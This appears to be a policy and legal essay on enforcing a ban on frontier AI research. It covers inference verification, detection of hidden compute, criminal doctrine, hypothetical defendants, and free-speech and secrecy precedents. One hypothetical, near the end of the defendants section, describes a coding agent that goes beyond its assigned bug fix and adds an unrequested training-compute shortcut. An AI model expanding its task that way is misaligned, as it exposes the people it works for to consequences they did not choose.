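An inspector can check whether a company's declared model produced a sample of its output by running that model on the same input and comparing the results. This used to be unreliable because small rounding differences between computers can change the text. In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the company and the inspector used the same random numbers, and more than 98% of tokens (words or parts of words) matched exactly. Within 300 tokens, the test could almost always detect that a company had substituted a compressed version of the model.

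Cankaya (2026) went further in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* and reproduced a model's internal calculations bit for bit. The inspector has to know the model, the software, the type of chip and how many requests the chip was processing together. With a few exceptions, a mismatch then means the declaration was wrong, so each check is pass or fail.

Inspectors could repeat a random sample of a company's computations rather than all of them. If 1% of the company's outputs came from an unapproved model, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But a match would only confirm the work that the company declared, so inspectors would still need other measurements to establish that the chips did nothing else.

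Deciding which models belong on the list is harder than identifying them. A model may fail a test because the testers didn't ask in the right way, so failure doesn't prove it lacks the ability. Developers can try to remove a model's research skills or train it to refuse, but Scher says neither method is robust yet. The closest precedent, software meant to stop people from copying films and music, has a poor record.

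A strict list would also be unpopular, because it would probably exclude the best coding models on the market, which can already complete many research tasks. If the authorities approved those models anyway, they would have to go back to monitoring what people asked the models to do.

### Clusters that nobody has declared

All four checks work only on computers that inspectors know about, and small sites are the hardest to find. Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult challenge for a research ban. Their owners could use them for experiments, or to run AI models that work through research ideas and write code.

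Electricity records could reveal some hidden computing sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that a site with 16 H100s would draw about 26 kilowatts including cooling, as much as 20 American households. Such a site would also run day and night, unlike most businesses. Utilities already look for unusual loads, and the power company in British Columbia used network data to help cut cannabis growers' electricity theft by more than 80%.

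But grid records show only how much electricity a customer uses, so they can't always distinguish a small cluster from a large customer's other uses of power. Inspectors would have to visit some sites. In many of Parshall's scenarios, the number of visits is similar to the roughly 30,000 workplace inspections that the American safety regulator OSHA carries out each year, so the programme would be large but not unprecedented.

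Parshall's calculation is about finding at least one site in a network of sites training a large model together. It is less reassuring about research, because a single site can be enough to develop a useful method. The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s would also allow a researcher to keep eight chips at home, so only the experiment would be illegal.

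## Proving the offence in court

Suppose the police search the home of someone who keeps eight chips there, and seize a hard disk, a notebook and some messages to a friend. In a common-law country such as the United States or England, a prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that this person did something the law forbids, with the state of mind the law specifies. American defendants can also argue that the law was too vague for them to know what it prohibited, and a judge who agrees would dismiss the charge regardless of the evidence.

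### Why a thought is not enough

Common-law courts don't punish thoughts. The 18th-century jurist William Blackstone argued on practical grounds that a court can't punish thoughts it has no way of knowing. A moral reason is that people don't fully choose their thoughts and never act on most of them. In *Robinson v. California* (1962), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to be addicted to drugs, because the law punished a condition without requiring any conduct. A law against having an idea for a better algorithm would presumably fail too.

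Writing the idea down is an act, and people have argued for centuries about whether it should be enough to convict someone. In 1683 the English republican Algernon Sidney was tried for treason, and a conviction required two witnesses. The prosecution had only one for the main charge, so the court accepted an unpublished manuscript from Sidney's study as the second, and the judge reasoned that to write is to act. The Crown executed Sidney, and Parliament annulled the conviction six years later.

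Two other American rules would protect someone whose research left little behind. In *Opper v. United States* (1954), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors need independent evidence to support a confession made after the crime. A researcher who told the police about a forbidden method worked out entirely in the head therefore couldn't be convicted on that confession alone. The Constitution also bars retroactive criminal laws, so prosecutors would have to show that the work took place after the ban began. That would be harder to show from a notebook, which is often undated, than from a code archive, which records dates.

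### Crimes that begin before any harm

If the offence is improving a frontier model, someone whose experiment fails hasn't committed it. But they may be guilty of an attempt if they ran the experiment in order to improve such a model. An attempt normally requires intent, not just recklessness.

Conduct becomes a criminal attempt later in England than in most American courts. The Criminal Attempts Act 1981 requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory". In *R v Geddes* (1996), the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of a man who had entered a school and left behind a rucksack containing a large knife, rope and tape, because he hadn't yet approached a pupil. If that was only preparation, a first test on a few chips probably is too, unless the statute makes the test itself a crime.

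Conspiracy comes closer to punishing thought, because the offence is the agreement itself, as in price-fixing. The general American conspiracy statute also requires one of the conspirators to do something towards the plan, but this "overt act" can be legal and trivial, such as booking computing time. Congress can drop the requirement, as it did for drug conspiracies, and England's general conspiracy law doesn't have it. A conspiracy does need at least two people, though, and under American federal law an undercover officer doesn't count as one of them. A sting against a lone researcher would therefore have to lead to some other charge, such as attempt.

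To prove possession, a prosecutor mainly has to show that someone knowingly had the forbidden material. The date of the research matters less, because a person who keeps a file after the ban begins still possesses it. A fair law would give people time to delete what they already had, but it could not make them forget it. A researcher who memorises a short algorithm and wipes the disk no longer possesses anything that a court would recognise.

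### What other laws mean by "develop"

Four laws against dangerous weapons, information or tools show how early in the work a crime can begin.

| Law | Forbidden conduct | State of mind | Longest sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Atomic Energy Act | Taking part in developing an atomic weapon; making or possessing one | Knowing | Life |
| US biological weapons statute | Developing, making or possessing a germ, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon | Knowing, and without a peaceful purpose | Life |
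| UK Terrorism Act 2000, section 58 | Recording, possessing or viewing online information likely to be useful to a terrorist | Knowing what kind of information it is | 15 years |
| UK Crime and Policing Act 2026, section 72 | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool for creating child abuse images | None stated, but ignorance can be a defence to possession or supply | 5 years |

The Atomic Energy Act doesn't define "development", but its definition of a weapon includes prototypes and test devices, and taking part in developing one would naturally include designing it. The minimum sentence for this offence is 25 years, longer than the maximum that Sanders and Casar propose.

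An FBI sting produced the closest thing to a test of whether planning alone counts as developing a weapon. Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, a physicist who had worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, gave an undercover agent posing as a Venezuelan official a 132-page plan for a Venezuelan nuclear weapons programme. In 2010 prosecutors charged Mascheroni and his wife, who had edited the plan, with conspiring to take part in developing an atomic weapon, although there was no bomb or nuclear material. Both pleaded guilty in 2013 to charges that included passing on secret nuclear data, so no jury decided whether the planning counted as development. The plan was enough for an indictment, but prosecutors could also charge the leak of secrets, which was much easier to prove. They would not have that alternative against an AI researcher who used only published papers.

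Most of the well-known convictions under the biological weapons statute involve people who had a toxin or its source. In 2014, a jury in Georgia convicted two militia members who had discussed making ricin and had gathered castor beans, which contain it. The beans made their discussions much easier to prosecute. The statute also exempts work for protection, "bona fide research" and other peaceful purposes. A ban on AI research could hardly include the same exemption for research.

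Under section 58 of the Terrorism Act, a person who writes down information that would give a terrorist practical help, even in a notebook, commits an offence unless they have a reasonable excuse, such as journalism or academic research. They can be guilty without sympathising with terrorism. In *R v G* (2009), a mentally ill prisoner said he had collected such material to provoke the prison staff, and the House of Lords ruled that this was not a reasonable excuse. An AI law could copy this structure and ban people from recording any method likely to be useful for building superintelligence. However, the ban would cover many textbooks, and a defence for academic research would let much of the restricted work continue.

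The child abuse offence is the newest, and it applies directly to AI tools. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026, but section 72 was still not in force in late July. Under the Act, a forbidden "thing" can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, and a person can commit the offence without producing an image. People who receive a tool they didn't ask for have a defence if they don't keep it for an unreasonable time. Managers who consent to an offence by their company are also guilty.

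The offence covers only things "made or adapted" for creating abuse images. An ordinary image model that somebody could misuse isn't automatically illegal, but a version trained for that purpose is. Planning alone probably isn't enough, although a file of settings might be. Equivalent wording in an AI law would cover code written for a frontier model. It wouldn't cover a general method, such as the passage-skipping trick, unless a prosecutor could prove what its author intended it for.

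### Whether the law gave fair warning

In the United States, a criminal law is void if ordinary people have to guess what it means. The Supreme Court set out that test in *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), which concerned an Oklahoma law requiring contractors to pay the "current rate" of wages in the "locality". The law didn't make clear which rate applied or how large the locality was. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Court struck down a California law requiring people stopped by police to produce "credible and reliable" identification, mainly because it let each officer decide what counted.

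Criminal laws don't have to be exact. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), a price-fixing case, the Supreme Court accepted that people sometimes go to prison because they misjudged a matter of degree. A year later, in *International Harvester v. Kentucky*, it rejected a law that made sellers work out what a fair price would have been in an imaginary market. The Court drew a similar distinction in *Johnson v. United States* (2015). It found a sentencing law void because judges had to imagine the ordinary version of a crime and estimate its risk, but it said that laws can have juries judge the risk of what a defendant actually did.

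An outcome definition raises both kinds of question. A jury can decide whether a particular system outperformed people on a list of tasks, though the lawyers would argue over the list. Deciding whether one of the system's traits "could lead to" superintelligence is closer to guessing at the imaginary market in Kentucky, because nobody has seen how a system gets from the trait to superintelligence. The Sanders–Casar bill reduces this problem by listing six traits. But if Reason is right that today's leading models already have them, every major company would be breaking the law as soon as it took effect, and a prosecutor could choose which one to charge, which is the kind of discretion the Court objected to in *Kolender*.

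A company might still lose a vagueness challenge. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court held that people whose conduct a law clearly covers can't challenge it on the grounds that it would be vague for somebody else. OpenAI publishes figures on how many research tasks its agents complete, so it would struggle to argue that it couldn't tell whether its models "greatly accelerate" AI research. A start-up with a modest coding assistant would have a much better argument. If a court found the list of traits void, it could probably strike out the list and keep the bill's pause on systems above a compute threshold.

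A country would have to pass a national law before anyone could go to prison under the topic definition in *Article VIII*. The phrase "computer artificial intelligence paradigms beyond machine learning" is extremely broad, and may forbid too much, but that doesn't make it vague. A specialist would mostly know what it covers, and courts tolerate technical terms that people in a trade understand. A vagueness challenge would be stronger against the clause on methods that "would improve" capabilities, because researchers often can't know before the experiment whether a method will do so. A test based on intent, as in Dean Ball's draft, would mostly remove that objection.

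English judges can't strike down an Act of Parliament for vagueness. If ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* became law, they would have to apply a definition that, as Out-Law News quotes it, depends on a system's capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities. They could read those words narrowly, or declare them incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires that people be able to foresee what counts as a crime, and leave Parliament to decide what to do. They are unlikely to face the question soon. More than 70 MPs and peers supported the bill in September, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

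### Knowledge, rulings and reports

Congress could make a ban easier to defend in court by punishing only people who know the facts that make their work illegal. Judges might add this requirement even if Congress didn't. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the defendant owned a rifle that could fire automatically, but said he hadn't known it could. The statute had no explicit knowledge requirement, but the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew, partly because the maximum sentence was ten years. A company could make the same argument about a model whose dangerous trait nobody had found.

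*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a LessWrong post, argues instead for strict liability, which means punishment without proof of intent, attached to measurable warning signs. The proposal is based on arms control limits, such as 8 kg of plutonium, and is meant to stop companies from treating vague rules like tax law and legally avoiding 80% of them. Strict liability is hard to justify when people could go to prison. The post cites American export controls as a precedent, but those impose fines without proof of fault and reserve prison for wilful violations. A model's capacity for deception is also harder to measure than plutonium, which an inspector can weigh, because the result depends on the test. A statute could make the rule clear by naming a test and a forbidden score, but companies would then train their models to stay just below that score.

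A knowledge requirement makes a vague law fairer only if there is something definite for the defendant to know. Congress could provide this by making the agency send a written warning first and punishing only people who continued after receiving it. Everyone could then violate the law once without punishment. That seems reasonable for a student, but if a company is about to start a large training run, its first violation might be the one the law most needs to prevent.

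Advance rulings, which *Article VIII* already promises, would give researchers something similar before they begin. Under *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), a court can't convict people for doing what responsible officials told them was legal. The US Justice Department gives companies advance opinions on foreign bribery law. Few companies ask for them, and an answer can take up to 30 days after a complete request. An AI agent might test an idea in an afternoon, so researchers would need much faster answers, or standing permission for whole categories of work.

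The offence would be clearer if the law required people to report accidental discoveries through the secure channel in *Article IX*, because prosecutors would only need to prove that someone understood what they had found and stayed silent. But in *Lambert v. California* (1957), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a woman who had failed to register with the police as a felon, because nothing had alerted her to the duty. A mathematician outside the field could also claim not to have known about the duty to report, though an employee of a licensed company hardly could.

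The Fifth Amendment limits the duty further, because nobody has to report their own crime. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Court ruled that a man could refuse to register an illegal shotgun because registering it would have been a confession. A reporting law would therefore need to bar prosecutors from using a report against the person who filed it. Some people would then do forbidden research on purpose and report the result as an accident. Most of them would gain little, though, because they would have to hand over the method and stop using it.

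### Four defendants

This section is about a hypothetical in which Congress has passed both the Sanders–Casar bill and a topic ban. The topic ban makes it a crime for anyone without a licence to knowingly design or test a method for making frontier models more capable or cheaper to train. It also covers attempts, conspiracies and knowing possession of such a method in writing or code, and it requires people to report accidental discoveries within 30 days. Free-speech defences could defeat some prosecutions under the ban.

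A mathematician's notebook contains a proof that a certain way of sampling data gives the least noisy average, but doesn't mention AI. The mathematician has built no system, so the Sanders–Casar bill doesn't apply. Under the topic ban, the notebook is evidence of an act that "design" could cover, but the prosecutor can't prove that the mathematician knew the proof would help train frontier models, or perhaps even that the work came after the ban. The likely verdict is not guilty. A note in the margin reading "this would halve their training bill" would be strong evidence of that knowledge. If messages also showed a friend at an AI company agreeing to try the method, both could be charged with conspiracy, and a conviction would be likely.

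The student has tested the passage-skipping trick on a tiny language model, using one graphics card. A good gaming card can perform roughly 10¹⁹ operations in a weekend, a thousandth of the lowest threshold in the treaty by Scher and colleagues. The code and results prove that the student ran the test, but it is much harder to prove from such a small test that the method would improve a frontier model. The prosecutor would do better to charge an attempt, which depends on what the student was trying to do. A student who only wanted a faster hobby project would probably go free. One who had posted online about beating the ban would probably be convicted, or would plead guilty in return for a short sentence.

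A team at a large company has found a way to make models follow instructions more reliably. The team calls this safety research, but the models also get better at everything else. The logs, code and approvals make the act easy to prove, so the trial would be about state of mind. If the law required a *purpose* of improving capabilities, the defence could call the whole team to testify that it wanted safer models, and some jurors might believe them. But the topic ban requires only knowledge, and a chart of rising capability scores in the team's own slides would be strong evidence of that.

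Managers might therefore tell the team not to run capability tests. This might not protect them, because American courts treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. A company is also generally liable for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work and partly for its benefit. So the company would probably settle before trial or, less likely, be convicted, while a junior researcher who had relied on the company lawyers' advice would have a good chance of acquittal. A licence granted in advance would avoid the trial. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the team would be breaking the law if the model had one of the six traits, whatever the team called the work.

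The last defendant is an engineer who asked an AI agent to fix a memory error in a training program. The agent fixed it, then found and added a way to cut the computation by a fifth. The agent can't be a defendant because, as LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out, the law puts duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons. For the same reason, the engineer can't have conspired with it. The engineer also didn't intend or know about the discovery, so the likely verdict on the original act is not guilty. The verdict could be different if the engineer had typed "make training cheaper by any means", because that instruction would have covered what the agent found.

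Once the engineer has read the agent's report, keeping the code is knowing possession, using it in the next training run is a more serious offence, and failing to report it within 30 days is a third. The agent's log might show when the engineer opened the report, but not whether they read as far as the paragraph about the shortcut. An engineer who deleted the code and reported it would be safe, while one who used it would probably be convicted. Engineers who approve hundreds of changes a week without reading them would usually be acquitted under a law that requires knowledge. Congress could extend the ban to recklessness, as the Sanders–Casar bill does, but a jury would then have to decide how carefully a person must read what their agents write.

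## Free speech, secrecy and academic freedom

The mathematician with the notebook and the student with the graphics card could also argue that the ban is unconstitutional. The First Amendment bars Congress from "abridging the freedom of speech", and much of what they did was writing. If a judge agreed, the prosecution would fail even if the statute were clear and the defendants had signed confessions.

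### The American argument

Defence lawyers would argue that code is speech because programmers write it partly for other people to read. They would also argue that researchers run experiments to learn things they can tell others, so a ban on experiments stops speech before it starts. And because the ban targets research by subject, they would say a court should apply strict scrutiny, the test for laws that restrict speech because of its content. Under that test, which few laws pass, the government would have to prove that the ban serves a compelling interest and restricts little more speech than necessary.

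American courts have mostly accepted the claim that code is speech, but they have said much less about experiments. They have often applied a less demanding test than strict scrutiny to laws aimed at what a program does.

### What the encryption cases decided

In the early 1990s the State Department controlled exports of encryption software as if it were a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle, whose source code (the version programmers read and write) filled fewer than four printed pages. He wrote it partly to expose a flaw in the rules. They restricted encryption but not hash functions, which turn data into a short fingerprint, and Snuffle could use a hash function to encrypt data. An official list of banned AI methods would invite similar demonstrations of its flaws.

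Officials said Bernstein needed a licence to publish the code, an explanation of it in English and, at first, the academic paper. Under the rules that followed, posting the code on the internet or showing it to a foreigner inside the United States counted as exporting it. A similar rule for AI code would restrict what most AI laboratories today could show their own staff, because they employ foreigners.

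In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of three Ninth Circuit judges ruled for Bernstein. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code also operates a machine. The judges answered that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that this shouldn't let officials censor speech. AI researchers now tell coding agents in plain English what to build, much as the judges predicted.

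The ruling was narrower than the slogan "code is speech" suggests. The judges objected to the licence requirement as a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before publication, because officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy. An application could also wait indefinitely once it reached the President, and no court could review a refusal. A licensing system with clear criteria, a deadline and an appeal might have survived.

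Within five months, a majority of the court's judges voted to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion in a brief order, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999). The government loosened the rules before the rehearing. According to Brausch's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2016), the case went back to the trial judge, who ruled in 2003 that Bernstein no longer had standing to sue. The 1999 opinion binds no court, though people still cite it as the case that established that code is speech.

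The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) binds federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs for a course on computers and the law. Officials allowed him to export a printed textbook chapter but required a licence for an electronic copy if it contained the restricted software. The judges held that the First Amendment protects source code, and compared it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can. But they added that courts should consider what the code does when weighing the government's interest. They discussed intermediate scrutiny, under which the government must have an important interest and show that the harm is real and that the rule would reduce it. They sent the case back without deciding whether the controls were valid.

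Later courts also called code speech but upheld the restrictions on it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law was aimed at what the program did and not at any idea in it. The D.C. Circuit took a similar view of the same law in *Green v. Department of Justice* (2022). *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) also cites a 2008 Arizona case in which a judge let prosecutors proceed against an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear simulation software.

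Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run AI models, because engineers read and discuss them. They think it probably doesn't protect a model's parameters, because nobody reads trillions of numbers to learn what someone thinks. They compare parameters to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and write that the Ninth Circuit refused to protect it, but the court expressly left that question open in *Bernstein*. The comparison might still persuade a court. If it did, that would be a problem for a research ban, because the algorithms would have more protection than the finished model.

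### Models and what they write

A ban on possessing certain models would also raise the question of whether their output is speech. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) bases its case on Americans' right to receive information, whoever or whatever produced it. Judges have not settled the question. In 2024 a federal judge in California blocked most of a state law against deceptive AI-made election material. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in a lawsuit over a teenager's death, declined to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output was speech.

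Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, argues that making a model can itself be expression. Özden compares it to the work in *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado couldn't force a designer to create wedding websites that contradicted her beliefs. Anthropic trains Claude on a written set of values, so on this view the government can't compel it to build a Claude with different ones. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, warns that regulating the content of such documents raises First Amendment problems. The argument would help a company defend its choice of values, but it doesn't extend to research that expresses no values, such as work on a faster attention algorithm.

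The old precedents may not last either. In the 2002 case *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, the Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-made images of child abuse that involved no real child. Lyons (2026) argues in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography* that the justices could not have imagined AI producing such images at scale, and that courts should reconsider their reasoning. A government lawyer could make a similar argument about the judges who protected four pages of encryption code in 1999.

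### Whether an experiment is speech

The legal scholar John Robertson argued in 1977 that a right to publish findings means little if the state can forbid people to find anything out. Some later decisions support this view. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink, although neither is speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Court wrote that the "creation and dissemination of information are speech".

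But the Supreme Court does not protect every activity that helps people learn. In *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965), it upheld a ban on travel to Cuba, even though the ban kept an American from seeing conditions there. The justices compared the ban to keeping the public out of the White House, which also limits what people can learn about their government. Officials routinely restrict experiments on people and animals, and the Court has never recognised a general right to do research. When federal courts struck down state bans on fetal experiments in 1986 and 1990, they found the laws too vague and, in the later case, a violation of privacy rights.

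The reason for the restriction may matter most. Governments regulate virus laboratories because a virus might escape, whatever the scientists write about it. A test of the passage-skipping trick on eight chips can't hurt anyone by itself. The state would forbid it because of what the researcher might learn and then use or tell others, so a ban on small AI experiments looks more like censorship than laboratory safety rules do. A ban on a very large training run is easier to defend, because the run produces the model that the government fears.

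In the Brookings article on the 2023 proposal for a pause, Villasenor goes further, seeing a "good (though untested)" argument that the First Amendment protects training too. He reasons that if a company may lawfully collect a large body of text, it has a right to train a model on it. A court that accepted this would have to review even compute thresholds as limits on speech, though it could still uphold them.

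### Secret from the moment of creation

The government's best precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress replaced with a similar law in 1954. It makes most information about designing nuclear weapons and producing their fuel secret automatically. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* (Quist, 2002) explains that such data is "born classified", even if a private person works it out without government help. In theory, someone could write down an original idea and not be allowed to keep what they wrote.

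The secrecy rules forbid passing the data to people without permission to see it, but not generating it, although a separate section bans taking part in developing a weapon. If Congress copied these rules for AI, the mathematician could go on proving theorems but might commit a crime by explaining one to a colleague.

The first draft of the 1946 law would have left basic science free and restricted only technical know-how. Congress couldn't find a workable line between them and restricted both. Officials later made an exception that might suit AI better. Research on most new methods of separating isotopes, which can be used to enrich uranium, stays open until a method shows "reasonable potential" for producing practical quantities. An AI law could similarly leave small experiments alone until a method worked at a larger scale, but the researcher might have published it by then.

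The nuclear rules have depended heavily on voluntary compliance. In 1950 officials asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb, and the magazine removed several sentences and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s the government asked four companies to stop private research on gas centrifuges, and they did. Quist counts only one case in which the government sued a private party that refused.

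In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which the journalist Howard Morland had pieced together from public sources and interviews. The government asked a federal judge to stop it. In the Pentagon Papers case eight years earlier, Justice Potter Stewart had written that such an order requires proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. The judge thought publishing the article met that standard and blocked it. About six months later, a newspaper printed essentially the same information, and the government dropped the case before the appeals court could rule.

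Nobody knows whether the Supreme Court would accept a law that makes privately created ideas secret from the moment they are conceived. An AI version would be harder to defend. The danger of a hydrogen bomb was well known in 1979, while a cheaper training method might cause harm only years later, after other people had built something with it. Mark and Scher accept that classifying AI research would be a "classic prior restraint" and presumptively unconstitutional. They think defending it may depend on persuading a court that misaligned AI poses an immediate enough threat.

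Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can also order private inventors who apply for a patent to keep their invention secret if a defence agency believes publication would harm national security. An order lasts up to a year, but officials can renew it repeatedly. Inventors can claim compensation for an order, and breaking one can bring two years in prison. About 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s. The law is easy to avoid because it covers only inventions that somebody tries to patent. A researcher who fears an order can publish the method in a paper instead, and a company can keep it as a trade secret.

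Scientists have sometimes kept secrets without a law requiring it. In 1940 American physicists withheld a paper showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists, whose own measurements were wrong, gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. But according to Quist, the scarcity of American papers on the atomic nucleus led a Russian expert to conclude that the United States had classified the subject. If AI laboratories suddenly stopped publishing on one kind of algorithm, rivals would probably conclude that the work was being kept secret.

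### What controls on cryptography achieved

Cryptography is a better comparison for AI than nuclear weapons are, because anyone with a computer can use a new method as soon as they know it. Governments tried to hold back cryptography for about 25 years.

Secrecy inside an organisation has sometimes delayed the spread of an idea by many years. By 1974 IBM researchers knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, and IBM kept it secret after talking to the National Security Agency. Two Israeli researchers rediscovered the method and published it around 1990. The delay was much shorter for public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Mathematicians at the British intelligence agency GCHQ invented it between 1970 and 1974, and the agency kept their work secret until 1997, but two Americans, Whitfield Diffie and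 Martin Hellman, published the basic idea in 1976. Several companies often pursue similar ideas in AI, so a method kept secret there would probably stay secret for closer to two years than sixteen.

Legal threats against academics achieved less. In 1977 an NSA employee wrote to an engineering society that publishing cryptographic research might break export law. On a lawyer's advice, Hellman presented two students' papers at a conference for them, and researchers at MIT waited some months before mailing out copies of a new encryption method. The following year, Justice Department lawyers concluded in an internal memo that requiring licences for such research was unconstitutional. The patent office issued a secrecy order on a cipher device by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, but after protests the government withdrew it within two months. The NSA then switched to persuasion, and from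 the early 1980s many researchers voluntarily sent it their papers before publication.

The controls worked better against products. American companies had to weaken the encryption in software they sold abroad or seek a licence, and many found it easier to ship a weak version. In 1995 a French student used borrowed computers to break the encryption in the export version of a web browser in about eight days. The controls delayed the spread of strong encryption to ordinary customers abroad, probably by several years.

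Encryption spread abroad despite the export rules. Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared overseas. The federal government investigated him for about three years and brought no charges. The export rules exempted printed books, so supporters later printed PGP's source code, shipped it to Europe and scanned it back into a computer. A 1999 survey from George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

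In January 2000 the US government dropped most of its export controls on encryption. American companies had complained for years about lost sales, online shopping needed strong encryption, and many members of Congress supported a bill to relax the rules. The lawsuits added pressure, but the Supreme Court never ruled on them. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the weak export-grade encryption from the 1990s.

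An AI ban would have one advantage over these controls, which is that a government could let an idea spread and still control the machines needed to use it. A cipher works on any laptop, but a better way to train frontier models is of limited use without a large cluster. That advantage shrinks as training gets cheaper. The history also suggests that commercial demand matters more than court rulings, because once businesses everywhere need a technology, a government that restricts it has to justify the lost sales every year.

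### Conditions on public money

Congress can usually refuse to pay for research that it couldn't ban. Since 1996 it has barred the use of federal health funds for research that destroys human embryos, but privately funded work remains legal in most states. From 2014 to 2017 the government paused funding for some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. It could also withhold funding for research on frontier training methods.

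The First Amendment limits the conditions the government can attach to grants, although the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Funding and the First Amendment* calls the case law "confusing and even incoherent". The government may generally make sure recipients spend a grant on its intended purpose, but it can't use the grant to control what they say with their own money. In 1991 a federal judge struck down a condition that required Stanford University scientists to get approval before publishing early results from federally funded work on an artificial heart. A similar clause in an AI grant would face the same challenge.

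Funding rules would affect universities far more than AI companies, which pay for most frontier research themselves. Universities could also lose talented researchers to those companies, where they would continue the work but publish less of it. That might suit a government worried about methods spreading, but it would not slow the leading laboratories.

### Which bans might survive

A president who tried to stop AI research by decree would face legal obstacles even apart from free speech. AEI's *Would It Even Be Constitutional to Pause AI?* (2024) found no clear power to halt it in the Defense Production Act or the emergency laws, and Mark and Scher agree that Congress would have to act. Villasenor predicted that a moratorium "would immediately be challenged in court" even if Congress passed it. That is almost certainly right, but the challenge might fail, and a judge could leave the law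 in force while the case continued.

The outcome would depend on what exactly the law restricts.

| Restriction | Likely test in an American court | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on chips or training compute | Intermediate scrutiny at most, unless a court accepts that training is speech | Good |
| Licence to release a model | Clear criteria, quick decisions and judicial review | Fair |
| Ban on small experiments | Unsettled | Uncertain |
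| Ban on publishing a method | Proof of direct, immediate and irreparable damage to block it in advance; probably strict scrutiny for later punishment | Poor |
| Condition on a grant | The condition must stay within the funded work | Good, but weak against companies |

The compute limit has a strong defense against a free speech challenge because it applies regardless of what a model says. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who burned his draft card in protest, because the government's reason for preserving draft cards had nothing to do with his message. The subject list in Article VIII has a much weaker defense because it defines forbidden work by topic and also restricts teaching and publishing. A judge would probably treat those restrictions as based on content.

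A ban might survive even strict scrutiny. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the Supreme Court let Congress ban people from training terrorist groups, even in peaceful skills, and it didn't require proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher think the same reasoning could justify restricting the release of dangerous models. But the Court stressed that the law left people free to speak independently about those groups. A professor who publishes a theorem isn't working with a terrorist organisation, so the case offers less support for censoring research.

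Mark and Scher are the most useful guides to the case for a narrow law, but Scher's institute wants to halt superintelligence research, and their analysis isn't definitive. Another version of their paper, Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, calls it a "starting point for future work". They also point to a conflict between speed and fair procedure. Getting approval to collect information from AI companies could alone take up to 208 days, so Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from some normal rules. Yet courts are more likely to accept a licensing scheme with strong procedural safeguards.

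Recent Supreme Court decisions offer some support for the government's side. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the justices assumed that forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or shut it down in the United States affected speech, but upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny because of national security. Thayer (2026), in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, argues that this and other recent rulings significantly weaken AI companies' free-speech claims. But Thayer writes mainly about protecting children from chatbots, and the TikTok ruling relied on the app's control by a foreign adversary, so neither settles how a court would treat an American researcher. TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* argues instead that most current proposals would fail strict scrutiny and that legislatures have little room to act.

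Some critics of AI regulation don't expect the First Amendment to prevent it. *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* notes that several justices have questioned whether AI is simply an extension of its user's will, and doubts that free speech protections will stop heavy regulation in practice. The blog post *LLMs and SCOTUS* treats AI output as speech but predicts that the Court will side with the government.

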